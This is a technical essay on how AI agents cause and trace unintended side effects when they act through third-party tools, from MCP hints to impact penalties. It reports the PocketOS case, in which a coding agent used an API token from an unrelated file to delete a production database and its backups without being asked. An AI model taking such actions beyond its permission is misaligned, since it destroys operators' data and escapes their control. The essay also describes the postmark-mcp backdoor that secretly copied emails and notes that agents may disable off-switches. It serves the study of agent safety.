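# Detecting and attributing unintended side effects when an AI agent acts through software it cannot inspect

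## How an agent acts through software it cannot inspect

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses again. Most actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, and very often someone else wrote and runs those programs. A call can therefore change things that were not part of the task, in places where neither the agent nor its operator (the person or organisation that deploys it and gives it access) can look. These unrequested changes are called side effects. Controlling side effects requires first noticing them and then tracing them to a cause, and both are harder when the software belongs to another company.

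### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gave the founder's account the next day, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gave Railway's a few days later. The two accounts agree on the command that deleted the data but disagree about who was to blame and partly about how the platform worked.

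According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it encountered mismatched credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token (a string that programs use as a password), found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of a storage volume (a virtual disk). The deletion took nine seconds. It erased the database and appeared to erase the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

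The incident happened on Friday, 24 April. Crane, writing on a Saturday, said it happened "yesterday afternoon", and he calls 23 April the day before it. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry also gives the 24th. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed a deletion through the API would be "scoped to staging only". It said it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, or read Railway's documentation. This answer should be treated with some caution because the model generated it afterward, in response to an angry question, and it is not a record of the process that produced the command. It also does not fit well with Railway's account, since the model described a staging volume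 and Abdelwahab described a production volume. Neither post establishes whether the volume belonged to production alone, in which case the agent picked the wrong target, or was used by both environments, in which case the agent picked the intended target but misjudged how far the deletion would reach.

Railway's *Backups* documentation included the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane quoted this line in his post the day after the deletion and complained that it was buried. A customer, tlonny, had already asked on Railway's forum how to avoid this problem, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. But neither the request nor the reply referred to that line, so a caller who did not look for it would not have learned of it.

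The speed of the deletion was harder to foresee. When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website for managing services, Railway held the deletion for 48 hours, during which the customer could undo it. The API, the interface for programs, deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab says deployment scripts had always relied on the API to run any operation that an authenticated program called. A customer who knew the dashboard well therefore had good reason to think that deletions were reversible, but would have been wrong about the API.

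PocketOS got its data back on Sunday 26 April. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" against hardware failure, even for customers who haven't configured their own backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane's statement that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. But Crane also says that he tagged Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and that 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had cascaded to the backups in a way that made them "look unavailable" in the interface, so for most of a weekend the damage looked worse than it was.

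Railway then changed the API so that volume deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard (*Changelog #0288*). Abdelwahab writes that the company also delays deleting the backups. However, when muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* replacing a database volume by accident in May, the forum reply offered the grace period for deleted volumes but apparently not for wiped ones. Railway now tells customers in a guide that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume itself.

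The parties disagreed about who was to blame. Crane blamed Cursor, whose advertised guardrails had not stopped the command, but he blamed Railway more because he regarded its faults as architectural: no confirmation step, backups on the same disk as the data, and tokens with too many permissions. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had called a legacy endpoint. Abdelwahab wrote that an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift, though he conceded that Railway's interface had steered the customer towards too broad a token. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X blamed PocketOS. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

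Both sides were partly right about the tokens. Crane had created his token to add and remove web domains, and he wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Those limits restrict where a token works, but apart from a separate login scheme for third-party apps, he lists nothing that restricts what it can do there. A project token meant for domains could therefore presumably still have deleted that project's volumes, but a token limited to staging might well have prevented the loss.

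### From generated text to a changed disk

A language model on its own changes nothing outside itself. It generates text, and some other program has to treat part of that text as an instruction. The most common standard for this arrangement is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Under MCP a tool provider runs a server that offers tools, and the operator runs a client that connects the model to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that deals with tools, sets out the exchange, which goes roughly like this:

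1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tools, each with a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema that states which arguments the tool accepts.
2. The client places these definitions in the model's context, the text from which the model generates its output, together with the user's task.
3. The model generates the name of a tool and a set of arguments. In the specification's own example these are `get_weather` and the location New York. At this point nothing has happened in the world.
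4. The client reads the name and arguments out of the model's output, may ask a person to approve them, and sends them to the server in a `tools/call` request.
5. The server runs whatever code its author has attached to that name.
6. The server returns a result, which the client adds to the model's context, and the loop continues.

An agent makes a weather query to get the text it returns, but it makes a deletion to change data on someone else's disk, and the returned text only reports that change. The tool provider wrote both of the model's sources of information about the change: the tool definition it received before the call and the result it received afterwards.

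A tool's result can contain content and a flag, `isError`, that marks a failed call, such as one with an invalid date. A provider may define a stricter output format, which the server must then follow, but the protocol does not require the result to list what the call changed. If a request succeeds but also destroys something else, the result has `isError` set to false, which is correct under the protocol. Providers can also attach annotations about a tool's behaviour, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server.

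The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. That person sees the tool's name and arguments. In the PocketOS case, these would have been `volumeDelete` and an identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`, from which nobody could tell whether the disk belonged to staging or production, or what else was on it. An attentive reviewer might still have stopped the call because the task involved no deletion. If the task had called for a deletion, the same screen would have given the reviewer no reason to object.

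The PocketOS agent used a terminal rather than MCP, calling Railway's API with `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, observes that an agent with a terminal and `curl` can do most of what MCP offers, and more flexibly, but that MCP tools are easier to audit and control. A predefined set of tools limits which operations an agent can request, but it doesn't change what each operation does once the server runs it, which was the source of the surprise with the backups. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection from Railway's own MCP server in claiming that an agent cannot "go rogue" because the server offers only predefined tools.

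### Four sources of opacity

A request can pass through third-party code, a remote service or another agent before taking effect. Any of these is an opaque intermediary if the caller cannot inspect how it works. The remedy depends on why the caller cannot inspect it.

The most obvious case is closed code, where the provider does not publish the program and the caller has to rely on the documentation and on trying it out. Model Context Protocol's general guidance describes tools as "arbitrary code execution". A tool called `delete_volume` does whatever its author programmed, which may not match its name. If the program runs on the operator's own machine, the operator can still watch which files it touches and which connections it opens.

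A caller cannot fully inspect software that runs on a provider's computers. Model Context Protocol's documentation distinguishes local servers, such as one that gives a model access to files on the same computer, from remote servers, which run on the provider's platform. Even if the provider of a remote server publishes its source code, the caller cannot verify that the provider runs that code, or see the configuration and stored data on which the server's behaviour depends. For example, whether deleting a volume destroys a backup depends on where the provider stored the backup, which the source code may not show.

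The software's behaviour can also change over time. Railway's correction is a benign example. Before the last week of April 2026, `volumeDelete` removed a volume immediately; afterwards, the identical request scheduled the removal for two days later, which made earlier test results out of date. MCP lets a server notify clients when its list of tools changes, but a provider can rewrite the code behind a tool without changing the list. Even a change to the list may reach the model late, because clients may cache the list for a period that the server specifies (five minutes in the specification's example).

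Onward delegation is the hardest to deal with, because the provider may not know the full effect of a request either. An MCP server often does none of the work itself. As AI Engineer explains, its handlers may call a separate backend such as an issue tracker, and that backend may call further services, or another agent that interprets the request afresh. Suppose an agent asks a storage service to delete a volume, and the service rents its disks from a third company that also removes snapshots of them. The service can accurately report everything it did and still omit the removal of the snapshots. A provider can make closed code readable by publishing it and version changes manageable by announcing them, but with delegation there may be no single party that could disclose the full effect.

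### Side effects, harms and unauthorised actions

Accounts of incidents like this one often confuse side effects, harms and unauthorised actions. A side effect is a change that the agent's action caused and that was not part of the requested task. A harm is a change that leaves someone worse off. An action is unauthorised if the person entitled to permit it did not. Any of these can occur without the others. Almost every tool call leaves a log entry on some server, which is a side effect that harms nobody. If an operator tells an agent to erase a customer list and regrets it the next day, the erasure is a harm but not a side effect, because it was the requested task. An agent that uses a stray access token to read a page of settings has acted without authorisation, even if it changed nothing of consequence.

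The deletion was "unauthorised" in the sense Crane cared about, because nobody had given permission, but Railway's server did authorise it in the technical sense, because the token was valid and carried the necessary rights. Access controls enforce only the technical sense, so they protect the operator only to the extent that a token's rights match what the operator would actually allow.

The PocketOS deletion was all of these at once, so it is a vivid example but does not separate them well. The harm also changed over time. On Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and some newer clients were still paying for accounts that no longer existed in the restored database. The recovery on Sunday reversed most of the data loss, but Crane and his customers had already spent a day piecing bookings together from payment records, calendars and emails.

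Agents also make destructive mistakes that don't involve hidden software behavior. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a later case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. Based on that description, the software may have worked exactly as documented, but on the wrong database. Checking the target would have helped in that case, but knowing more about the tool would not have.

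Detecting a side effect means establishing what changed, while attributing it means linking the change to a cause, such as a particular call, a component or a party's decision. At PocketOS, the loss was easy to attribute to a call because the command was on record and the database vanished within seconds of it. People made mistakes in detection because the interface suggested that backups had disappeared when recoverable copies still existed. The reverse is at least as common in principle. If an engineer finds a volume missing, and two agents and a deployment script all share one token, the engineer knows that the volume is gone but not what deleted it. Even after a loss is traced to a call, it may be unclear how to divide responsibility among the parties. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed numerical degrees of responsibility for this purpose.

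### The storage example

A smaller, invented case is a better test of detection and attribution methods than the real incident because it isolates the difficulty. In the real incident, too much went wrong at once, and some of the facts are still disputed.

An operator that keeps its data at an outside storage service is running out of space and asks an agent to free some. The agent has permission to delete a test volume that nobody needs any more. According to the service's documentation, deleting the volume removes only that volume. However, the service has also stored the only copy of the operator's production database backups there, so the deletion removes them too. The agent sends the call, and the service replies only "success".

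The agent had permission to delete the volume, and doing so was a reasonable way to carry out the task. Deleting the volume also destroyed the backups, a side effect that the documentation did not warn about. The operator would still have a backup if the agent had not deleted the volume, if the service had not deleted the backups with it, or if the operator had kept a copy elsewhere.

The production database is untouched and keeps running. No customer complains, no alarm sounds, the operator has the free space it asked for, and the agent's log lists the task as completed. The operator may discover the loss only when it needs to restore something, perhaps months later. By then the service may have changed its software, and the agent may have made thousands of other calls.

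## What can be known about a tool's effects before it is called

In the storage example, the agent relied on the service's documentation, which did not mention the backups. Documentation is the weakest of several sources that an agent or its operator can consult before a call. Providers can also attach standard labels to a tool, someone can write a formal specification of what a call requires and changes, and if the code is available, a program can analyze it to work out what the tool is able to do. These sources differ in how much they can express and in whom the operator has to trust. When the provider keeps its code private and runs it on its own machines, nearly all of them require the operator to trust the provider.

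### Descriptions and hints

An agent picks a tool mostly by its description, and MCP does not check that description against the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared the two for 17,030 tools. Of the tools whose description and code did not match, 75.2% functioned differently from their description, and the other 24.8% had side effects that the description left out. This comparison requires the source code, so nobody outside the provider can make it for a proprietary service.

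An accurate description can be just as unhelpful. In the storage example, "Deletes a volume" is accurate, but the tool's author wrote it once for all customers, and the damage depended on what the service had put on one customer's volume.

Since March 2025, MCP has also let a provider attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) defines the hints and gives the value a client should assume for each if it is missing. The last column below applies them to the storage service's deletion tool.

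| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed if missing | Accurate value for the deletion tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy things, as opposed to only adding them? | true | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | false | true |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it interact with an open world of external entities? | true | arguable, since "external" has no fixed meaning |

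Even if the service filled in all of these accurately, the agent would know only that the call destroys something. The same values would fit the deletion of an empty disk. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out other gaps: no hint indicates whether the caller can reverse an effect, look up the outcome of an interrupted call, or safely run two calls in either order.

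MCP's tool annotations are also only advisory. When MCP's designers reviewed the original proposal, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. They decided to call every annotation a hint and let each client choose how much weight to give it. A client might skip the confirmation prompt for a tool that the company's own server marks as read-only, but ignore the same mark from an unknown server. The maintainers argue that any safeguard that depends on the label being true belongs in the authorisation layer or the runtime.

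This is still the position in the current specification. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the hints in the July 2026 revision. An interest group within Model Context Protocol is considering several extensions, including annotations that a server would compute at run time. These could matter a good deal for deletions, because a fixed label is the same whether the tool deletes a scratch file or a production backup.

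Providers use the existing hints unevenly. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools carried no hints. Trofimov and Novikov collected 98,291 tools from remote servers on 27 July 2026. Of these, 74.0% had at least one hint, but a single publisher had labelled all of its 44,227 tools, and without that publisher the figure was 52.8%. Only 3.1% of the tools carried a meaningful "destructive" label (the label means nothing on a tool also marked read-only). Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so the share that can destroy something is unknown and may well be higher.

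A client that follows the pessimistic defaults must treat every unlabelled tool as destructive. For Afsar's sample, it would have to ask a person to confirm calls to more than half of the tools, and people who see that many prompts presumably stop reading them.

### Typed effects and contracts

A more useful label would name the things that a call touches. Compilers have worked with such labels since the 1980s: a type-and-effect system records which parts of memory a piece of code may read or write, so that the compiler knows which operations it can safely reorder. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, apply the idea to agents' tools. Each tool in their simulated office has one of four effect types:

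- *pure*: it computes a result from its arguments alone;
- *read*: it looks at stored data without changing it;
- *write*: it makes a change that someone can correct later;
- *destructive*: it makes a change that nobody can take back.

Tools are classified by their consequences, so sending an email counts as destructive even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. Each tool also has a footprint, a pattern that names the resources it reads and writes. For `update_event`, the footprint is `event:{event_id}`, meaning the one event whose identifier the agent supplies.

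In this notation, the storage service's documentation amounts to a write footprint of `volume:{id}`, and an accurate declaration would add something like `backup:*`. Software on the operator's side could then detect that the task did not mention backups and stop the call, without interpreting any prose. But the service's provider would first have to realise that the deletion affects the backups and then declare it. Kovalenko and Redchych did not face this problem because they wrote both the tools and the declarations.

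*Atomix* (2026) describes a runtime that treats an agent's tool calls as transactions, and reports tests with deliberate errors in the declarations, with 200 trials for each kind of error. Declaring too broad a scope did not harm safety. Declaring too narrow a scope led to 66 violations of the rules the runtime was supposed to maintain, and putting effects in the wrong class let 17 irreversible effects through. The storage service's documentation errs in the dangerous direction by giving too narrow a scope.

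A full contract covers what must be true before a call as well as what the call changes. This idea comes from classical AI planning, where the STRIPS system of 1971 represented each action by its preconditions and effects. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, write a tool's contract as

c = (R, E, ρ, k)

where R is the set of facts that the tool requires, E is the set of facts that it produces, ρ is a risk label such as "high", and k is an optional estimate of cost. Writing these by hand for thousands of changing tools would be impractical, so Babu and Iyer had language models infer them. The models worked from each tool's name, description, schema and documentation, and in some conditions from traces that recorded the state before and after a call. A filter then used the contracts to show the agent only the tool it needed next.

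The test involved 100 synthetic tools and 102 tasks with calendars, email and files. When Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the contracts from documentation, the filter offered the correct next tool at 84.1% of steps; with traces, it did so at every step. One reason for the difference was that the documentation described a calendar search as returning a list of events, while the traces showed that it also returned the event identifier the next tool needed. Averaged over four models, agents completed 98.0% of tasks with the learned contracts, 99.0% with hand-written ones and 77.5% when they saw all 100 tools.

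These are good results, but they mostly concern what a tool is for, which is easier to learn than what else it does. E contains facts that a call makes true. Unlike STRIPS, it has no separate place for facts that a call makes false, so someone would need to define a fact such as "backups deleted" before a model could put it in a contract. The inferred risk labels were also much less accurate than the rest. Across the models tested, they were right about two thirds of the time, and they were no more accurate with full documentation than with a short description.

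Traces would help less with a remote service than they did in the benchmark, which recorded the complete state after each call. A customer of the storage service sees only the reply. Even a complete record of a hundred earlier deletions would make deletion look harmless if none of those volumes had held backups. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that real traces may miss rare but important behaviour.

### Scoring whether anyone could undo the call

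Judging whether a call is reversible may be easier than listing everything it changes. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that checks whether a call is reversible before each call that would change data. A human curator first assigns every such tool, with confidence w, to one of five tiers, each with a score between 0 and 1.

1. Another tool exactly reverses the call: the score is w.
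2. Reversal is possible under some condition: the score is w if the condition currently holds, and otherwise 0.
3. Another tool compensates for the call at a loss, such as a cancellation fee: the score is w × (1 − loss).
4. The call uses something up irreversibly: the score is 0.
5. The call has effects outside the system: the score is 0.

POLAR then searches for a sequence of steps π that would undo the proposed action, and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step u:

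φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

It vetoes the action if it finds no such sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose a curator reads the storage service's documentation and concludes that a new empty volume would adequately replace a test volume that nobody needs. The curator chooses the third tier, with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, so the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and POLAR approves the deletion. A curator who knew about the backups would have chosen the fourth tier, and the score of 0 would have blocked the deletion. Both scores are calculated correctly, but the decision depends on the backups, which only the provider knew about.

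Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. On the airline tasks, average task reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models. But it rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. The retail results were often worse than with no gate, plausibly because POLAR refused returns and exchanges that customers had a right to request. With gpt-oss-120B, it blocked 150 returns of delivered orders.

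The reversibility information may not have caused the gains. In one comparison, the researchers restricted POLAR to the first tier, which contained no airline tools, so the gate vetoed nearly every change. Reward rose by 0.087, against 0.080 with the tiers in use, so blocking nearly all changes did about as well. Reward measures completed tasks, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the number of accidents that POLAR prevented is unknown.

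POLAR checks the second-tier conditions against the current state, which it rebuilds from the benchmark's own database. An operator calling a remote service has no comparable view of the provider's database, so cannot check the conditions this way.

### Do agents act on what they know about effects?

All of this assumes that better information leads to better decisions. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, sets out when information is indispensable. Let h and h′ be two possible histories, Γ(h) what the interface shows the agent after history h, and A(h) the set of actions that would then be safe. The agent is in trouble if

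Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

that is, if the two histories look identical but no action is safe in both. A typical case is a payment request that times out. If the payment went through, repeating the request charges the customer twice, and if it did not, the agent has to try again. A stronger model may guess better, but no model can guarantee the right choice. The provider can either reveal which history occurred or make some action safe in both, for example by ensuring that a repeated request has no further effect.

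The storage example does not quite meet this definition. After the reply "success", making a new copy of the production database is safe whether or not the old backups survived. An agent that understood how little it could infer from the reply could always make that copy, although this precaution is awkward when the task is to free space.

Wang tested the argument by varying only the interface while holding the task, backend, fault and model fixed. The tests ran three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) through six workloads and produced 2,385 rows of results. In one workload, where the backend carried out a request and then lost the reply, an interface with explicit effect semantics reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points compared with an ordinary one. In another, where the data or the agent's permissions changed between planning and acting, the improved interface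 reduced unsafe commits by 50.0 points. Each comparison used 72 matched pairs of runs. When Wang repeated these tests on a persistent SQLite database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe commits, and the stronger ones produced none.

These differences are large, but Wang triggered the faults on purpose, so they do not show how often such failures occur in practice. More importantly, the software behind the improved interfaces not only gave the agent more information but also suppressed duplicates and refused writes based on outdated data. Some of the improvement, perhaps most of it, would have occurred even if the agent had ignored the extra information.

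Kovalenko and Redchych came closer to testing information by itself, and they found much less. In their simulated office, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks. After they trained it on examples in which the agent asks first, it solved 99% of these tasks and made almost no unconfirmed calls. They then tested it in an online shop with 17 unfamiliar tools, where it made 24 unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds in 547 tasks, compared with 7 by the untrained model.

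The original training data gave each tool's name, description and parameters, but not its effect type. Kovalenko and Redchych suspected that the model had learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before destructive actions in general. They trained another version with each tool's effect written into its description, and renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples so that the model could not rely on their names. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which was not statistically significant, but the share of purchase tasks that the model completed properly, after a confirmation, rose from 32% to 50%.

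This experiment doesn't show whether larger models would make better use of the same labels. A correct label in the description may not change what the agent does, so it is safer to have the client software read the label and hold the call until someone approves it. This works even if the label has no effect on the model.

### Deriving the effects from the code

A label's accuracy depends on the person who wrote it. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the label from the code instead, and then enforcing it. The group, at Brown University, gives the example of a tool called `write_file`, which is described as writing content to a file. It does this, but it also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service. Open-source developers might not mind this, but a company with a secret codebase might consider it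 a leak.

Their design has five parts:

1. **Static analysis.** The tool's developer runs a program that examines the code without executing it and considers every path that the code could take. It looks for library functions that write files, open network connections or otherwise affect the outside world. For `write_file` it produces a summary, called a synopsis, with entries for a file write and a network write. The second entry exposes the metrics.
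2. **A policy check.** The server sends the synopsis to the operator's client when it connects. Before each call, the client compares the synopsis with a policy for the current task, such as "write files only in the workspace, and send nothing over the network if the session involves sensitive data".
3. **Small sandboxes.** The analysis cannot predict which file `write_file` will change, because the path arrives only with the call. It has to assume that any file is possible, and the client would then have to reject the tool. So the developer wraps each file write in a small piece of checking code, which refuses paths outside the permitted folder. The client sends the permitted limits along with each call.
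4. **A check on the sandboxes.** The developer might forget a sandbox or fail to pass the limits on. A second analysis finds any effect that bypasses the sandboxes, and any code that could alter the limits on the way.
5. **Attestation.** The operator of a remote tool also needs evidence that the server is running the code that went through the analysis. Special hardware, such as a Trusted Platform Module or Intel's SGX, can measure the running program and sign the measurement, which the client compares with the expected value.

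Analysis covers everything the tool might do but gives little detail, so it makes sense to pair it with a sandbox, which shows specific effects but only where someone has set one up.

Adam and colleagues built the analysis, the sandboxes and a modified client for tools written in the programming language Rust, but only proposed attestation. They tested the prototype on one real MCP server for software developers, using three scenarios. In the first, a user asks the agent to save an access key in a project folder and edit a settings file elsewhere, and in the harmful version the agent guesses the wrong folder. The second uses a server to which the researchers had added the hidden metrics. In the third, the agent publishes a project on GitHub, and in the harmful version the project contains a secret key. The researchers recorded sessions with two Claude Haiku models and replayed them under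 four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked the settings edit the user had asked for. Static analysis alone also blocked the edit, because the analysis could not determine where the tool would write.

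Six cases on one server illustrate the design but are too few to measure how well it works. The researchers also supplied a suitable policy for every request, which in practice a person or a model would have to write. The design depends on the developer adding sandboxes. Many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, which are considerably harder to analyze reliably than Rust, so operators should expect more false alarms.

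This approach could work even if a tool's code is private. A provider could let an auditor run the analysis, publish only the synopsis, and use attestation to show that it runs the audited program. A bigger problem is that the analysis does not follow calls into databases, shell commands or web services. The storage service's deletion tool may only pass a request to another system. Its synopsis would then list a network write but no effect on backups. The prototype can restrict a tool to certain internet domains, but harmless and disastrous deletions go to the same domain. Even analysing the backend's code would not reveal what is stored on a particular volume.

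The share of servers whose code operators can examine is also shrinking. Afsar counted 12,004 servers in the registry that were available only remotely on 22 August 2026, and 10,530 that were available only for local installation. Five weeks earlier, there were more local-only servers than remote-only ones.

### A tool that changed after people trusted it

A check made before a call applies only to the version checked. The creator of postmark-mcp, a package for sending email through the service Postmark, exploited this in September 2025. Postmark, which had nothing to do with the package, says the creator impersonated the company and built trust over 15 versions before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16. From then on, the tool secretly sent a blind copy of every email to the creator's server. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms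 the version and the method.

The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the change took a single line of code and puts downloads at 1,500 a week. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and version 1.0.16 to 17 September. If those dates are right, the fifteen clean versions were all released within two days, and users came to trust the package quickly.

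Version 1.0.16 would not have required changing any of the labels discussed above. The tool still sent email, and it was no more or less destructive or repeatable than before. Attestation would have shown that the program had changed, which is a good reason to analyse it again. But the new synopsis might well have matched the old one, because a blind copy only adds a recipient to a request that an email tool has to send anyway. To catch the blind copy, the policy would have had to compare the recipients in the outgoing message with those the agent had specified.

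The security firm Koi Security was able to find the backdoor line because anyone could download the package. Users who had stayed on version 1.0.15 were not exposed. Customers of a remote service can't inspect the new version or keep the old one, because the provider replaces the code for everyone at once.

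## Penalising impact when the effects are hidden

An agent can use a tool carefully without knowing everything the tool does. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, researchers have proposed subtracting an impact penalty from the reward whenever the agent changes the world. This is attractive because the designer does not have to list every possible side effect in advance. But the penalty is only as good as the estimate of how much the world has changed, and an agent that acts through another company's software is poorly placed to make that estimate.

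### Reward minus deviation

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of the proposals:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(x, b)

Here x is the actual state of the world. The baseline b is the state the world would be in under some reference course of events, such as the agent doing nothing. The function d measures how far x deviates from b, and λ sets the penalty per unit of deviation.

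Many tasks require irreversible changes, which is a reason to penalise such changes rather than forbid them outright. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. The reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the moment saved by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

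An obvious choice for d is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. This makes breaking one vase as bad as breaking a hundred, because the agent can undo neither. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state:

d(x, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0), over all states s in S

S is the set of all possible states. R(x, s) is 1 if the agent is already in state s, gets smaller the more steps the agent needs to reach s, and is 0 if the agent cannot reach it. Only losses count, because the formula replaces any gain with zero.

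Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured the change in what the agent could achieve rather than in where it could go. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies some auxiliary goals in addition to the task. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward that the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are:

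PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|, over all auxiliary goals i

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE is usually the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅), and it stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch can achieve much more than it could have after a shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

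The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. They argue that this works because very different goals tend to depend on the same things, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue some goals usually preserves its ability to pursue others.

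### Which changes count as the agent's

The choice of baseline determines which changes the agent is penalised for. Suppose that the storage service removes the backups two days after it deletes the volume, and that it also deletes some expired log files every night, whatever the agent does.

| Baseline | Reference state | Removal of the backups, two days after the call | Nightly deletion of log files |
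|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | Counts once it happens | Counts |
| Inaction | The world now, had the agent never acted | Counts once it happens | Does not count |
| Stepwise inaction | The world now, had the agent skipped only its latest action | Does not count unless the agent simulates ahead | Does not count |

A starting-state baseline penalises the agent when the service deletes expired log files, so the agent has a reason to stop the deletion. Krakovna and colleagues call this kind of behaviour interference. They tested for it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square. With this baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the sushi off the belt on the way, preventing the customer from eating it.

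The inaction baseline removes that incentive but can create another, to undo the task's effects after collecting the reward, which is known as offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it existed. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. An agent that frees disk space could collect its reward and then fill the disk again.

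Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. The agent is penalised for each change once, when it makes it, and reversing the change later does not reduce the penalty. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent should sometimes reverse a change. In an example they discuss, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Similarly, if an agent destroyed the backups by accident, making a fresh copy of the database would not reduce its penalty. AUP could even penalise the copy, because making it increases what the agent can achieve.

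Delays are a bigger problem for the stepwise baseline. Immediately after the agent's call, the backups exist whether or not it made the call. When the service removes them two days later, the agent's latest action is something else, and skipping that action would not have saved them, so the comparison never shows a loss. The standard remedy is to simulate the future with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing further, and compare the two throughout. For a remote service, this means simulating what the service will do over the next two days.

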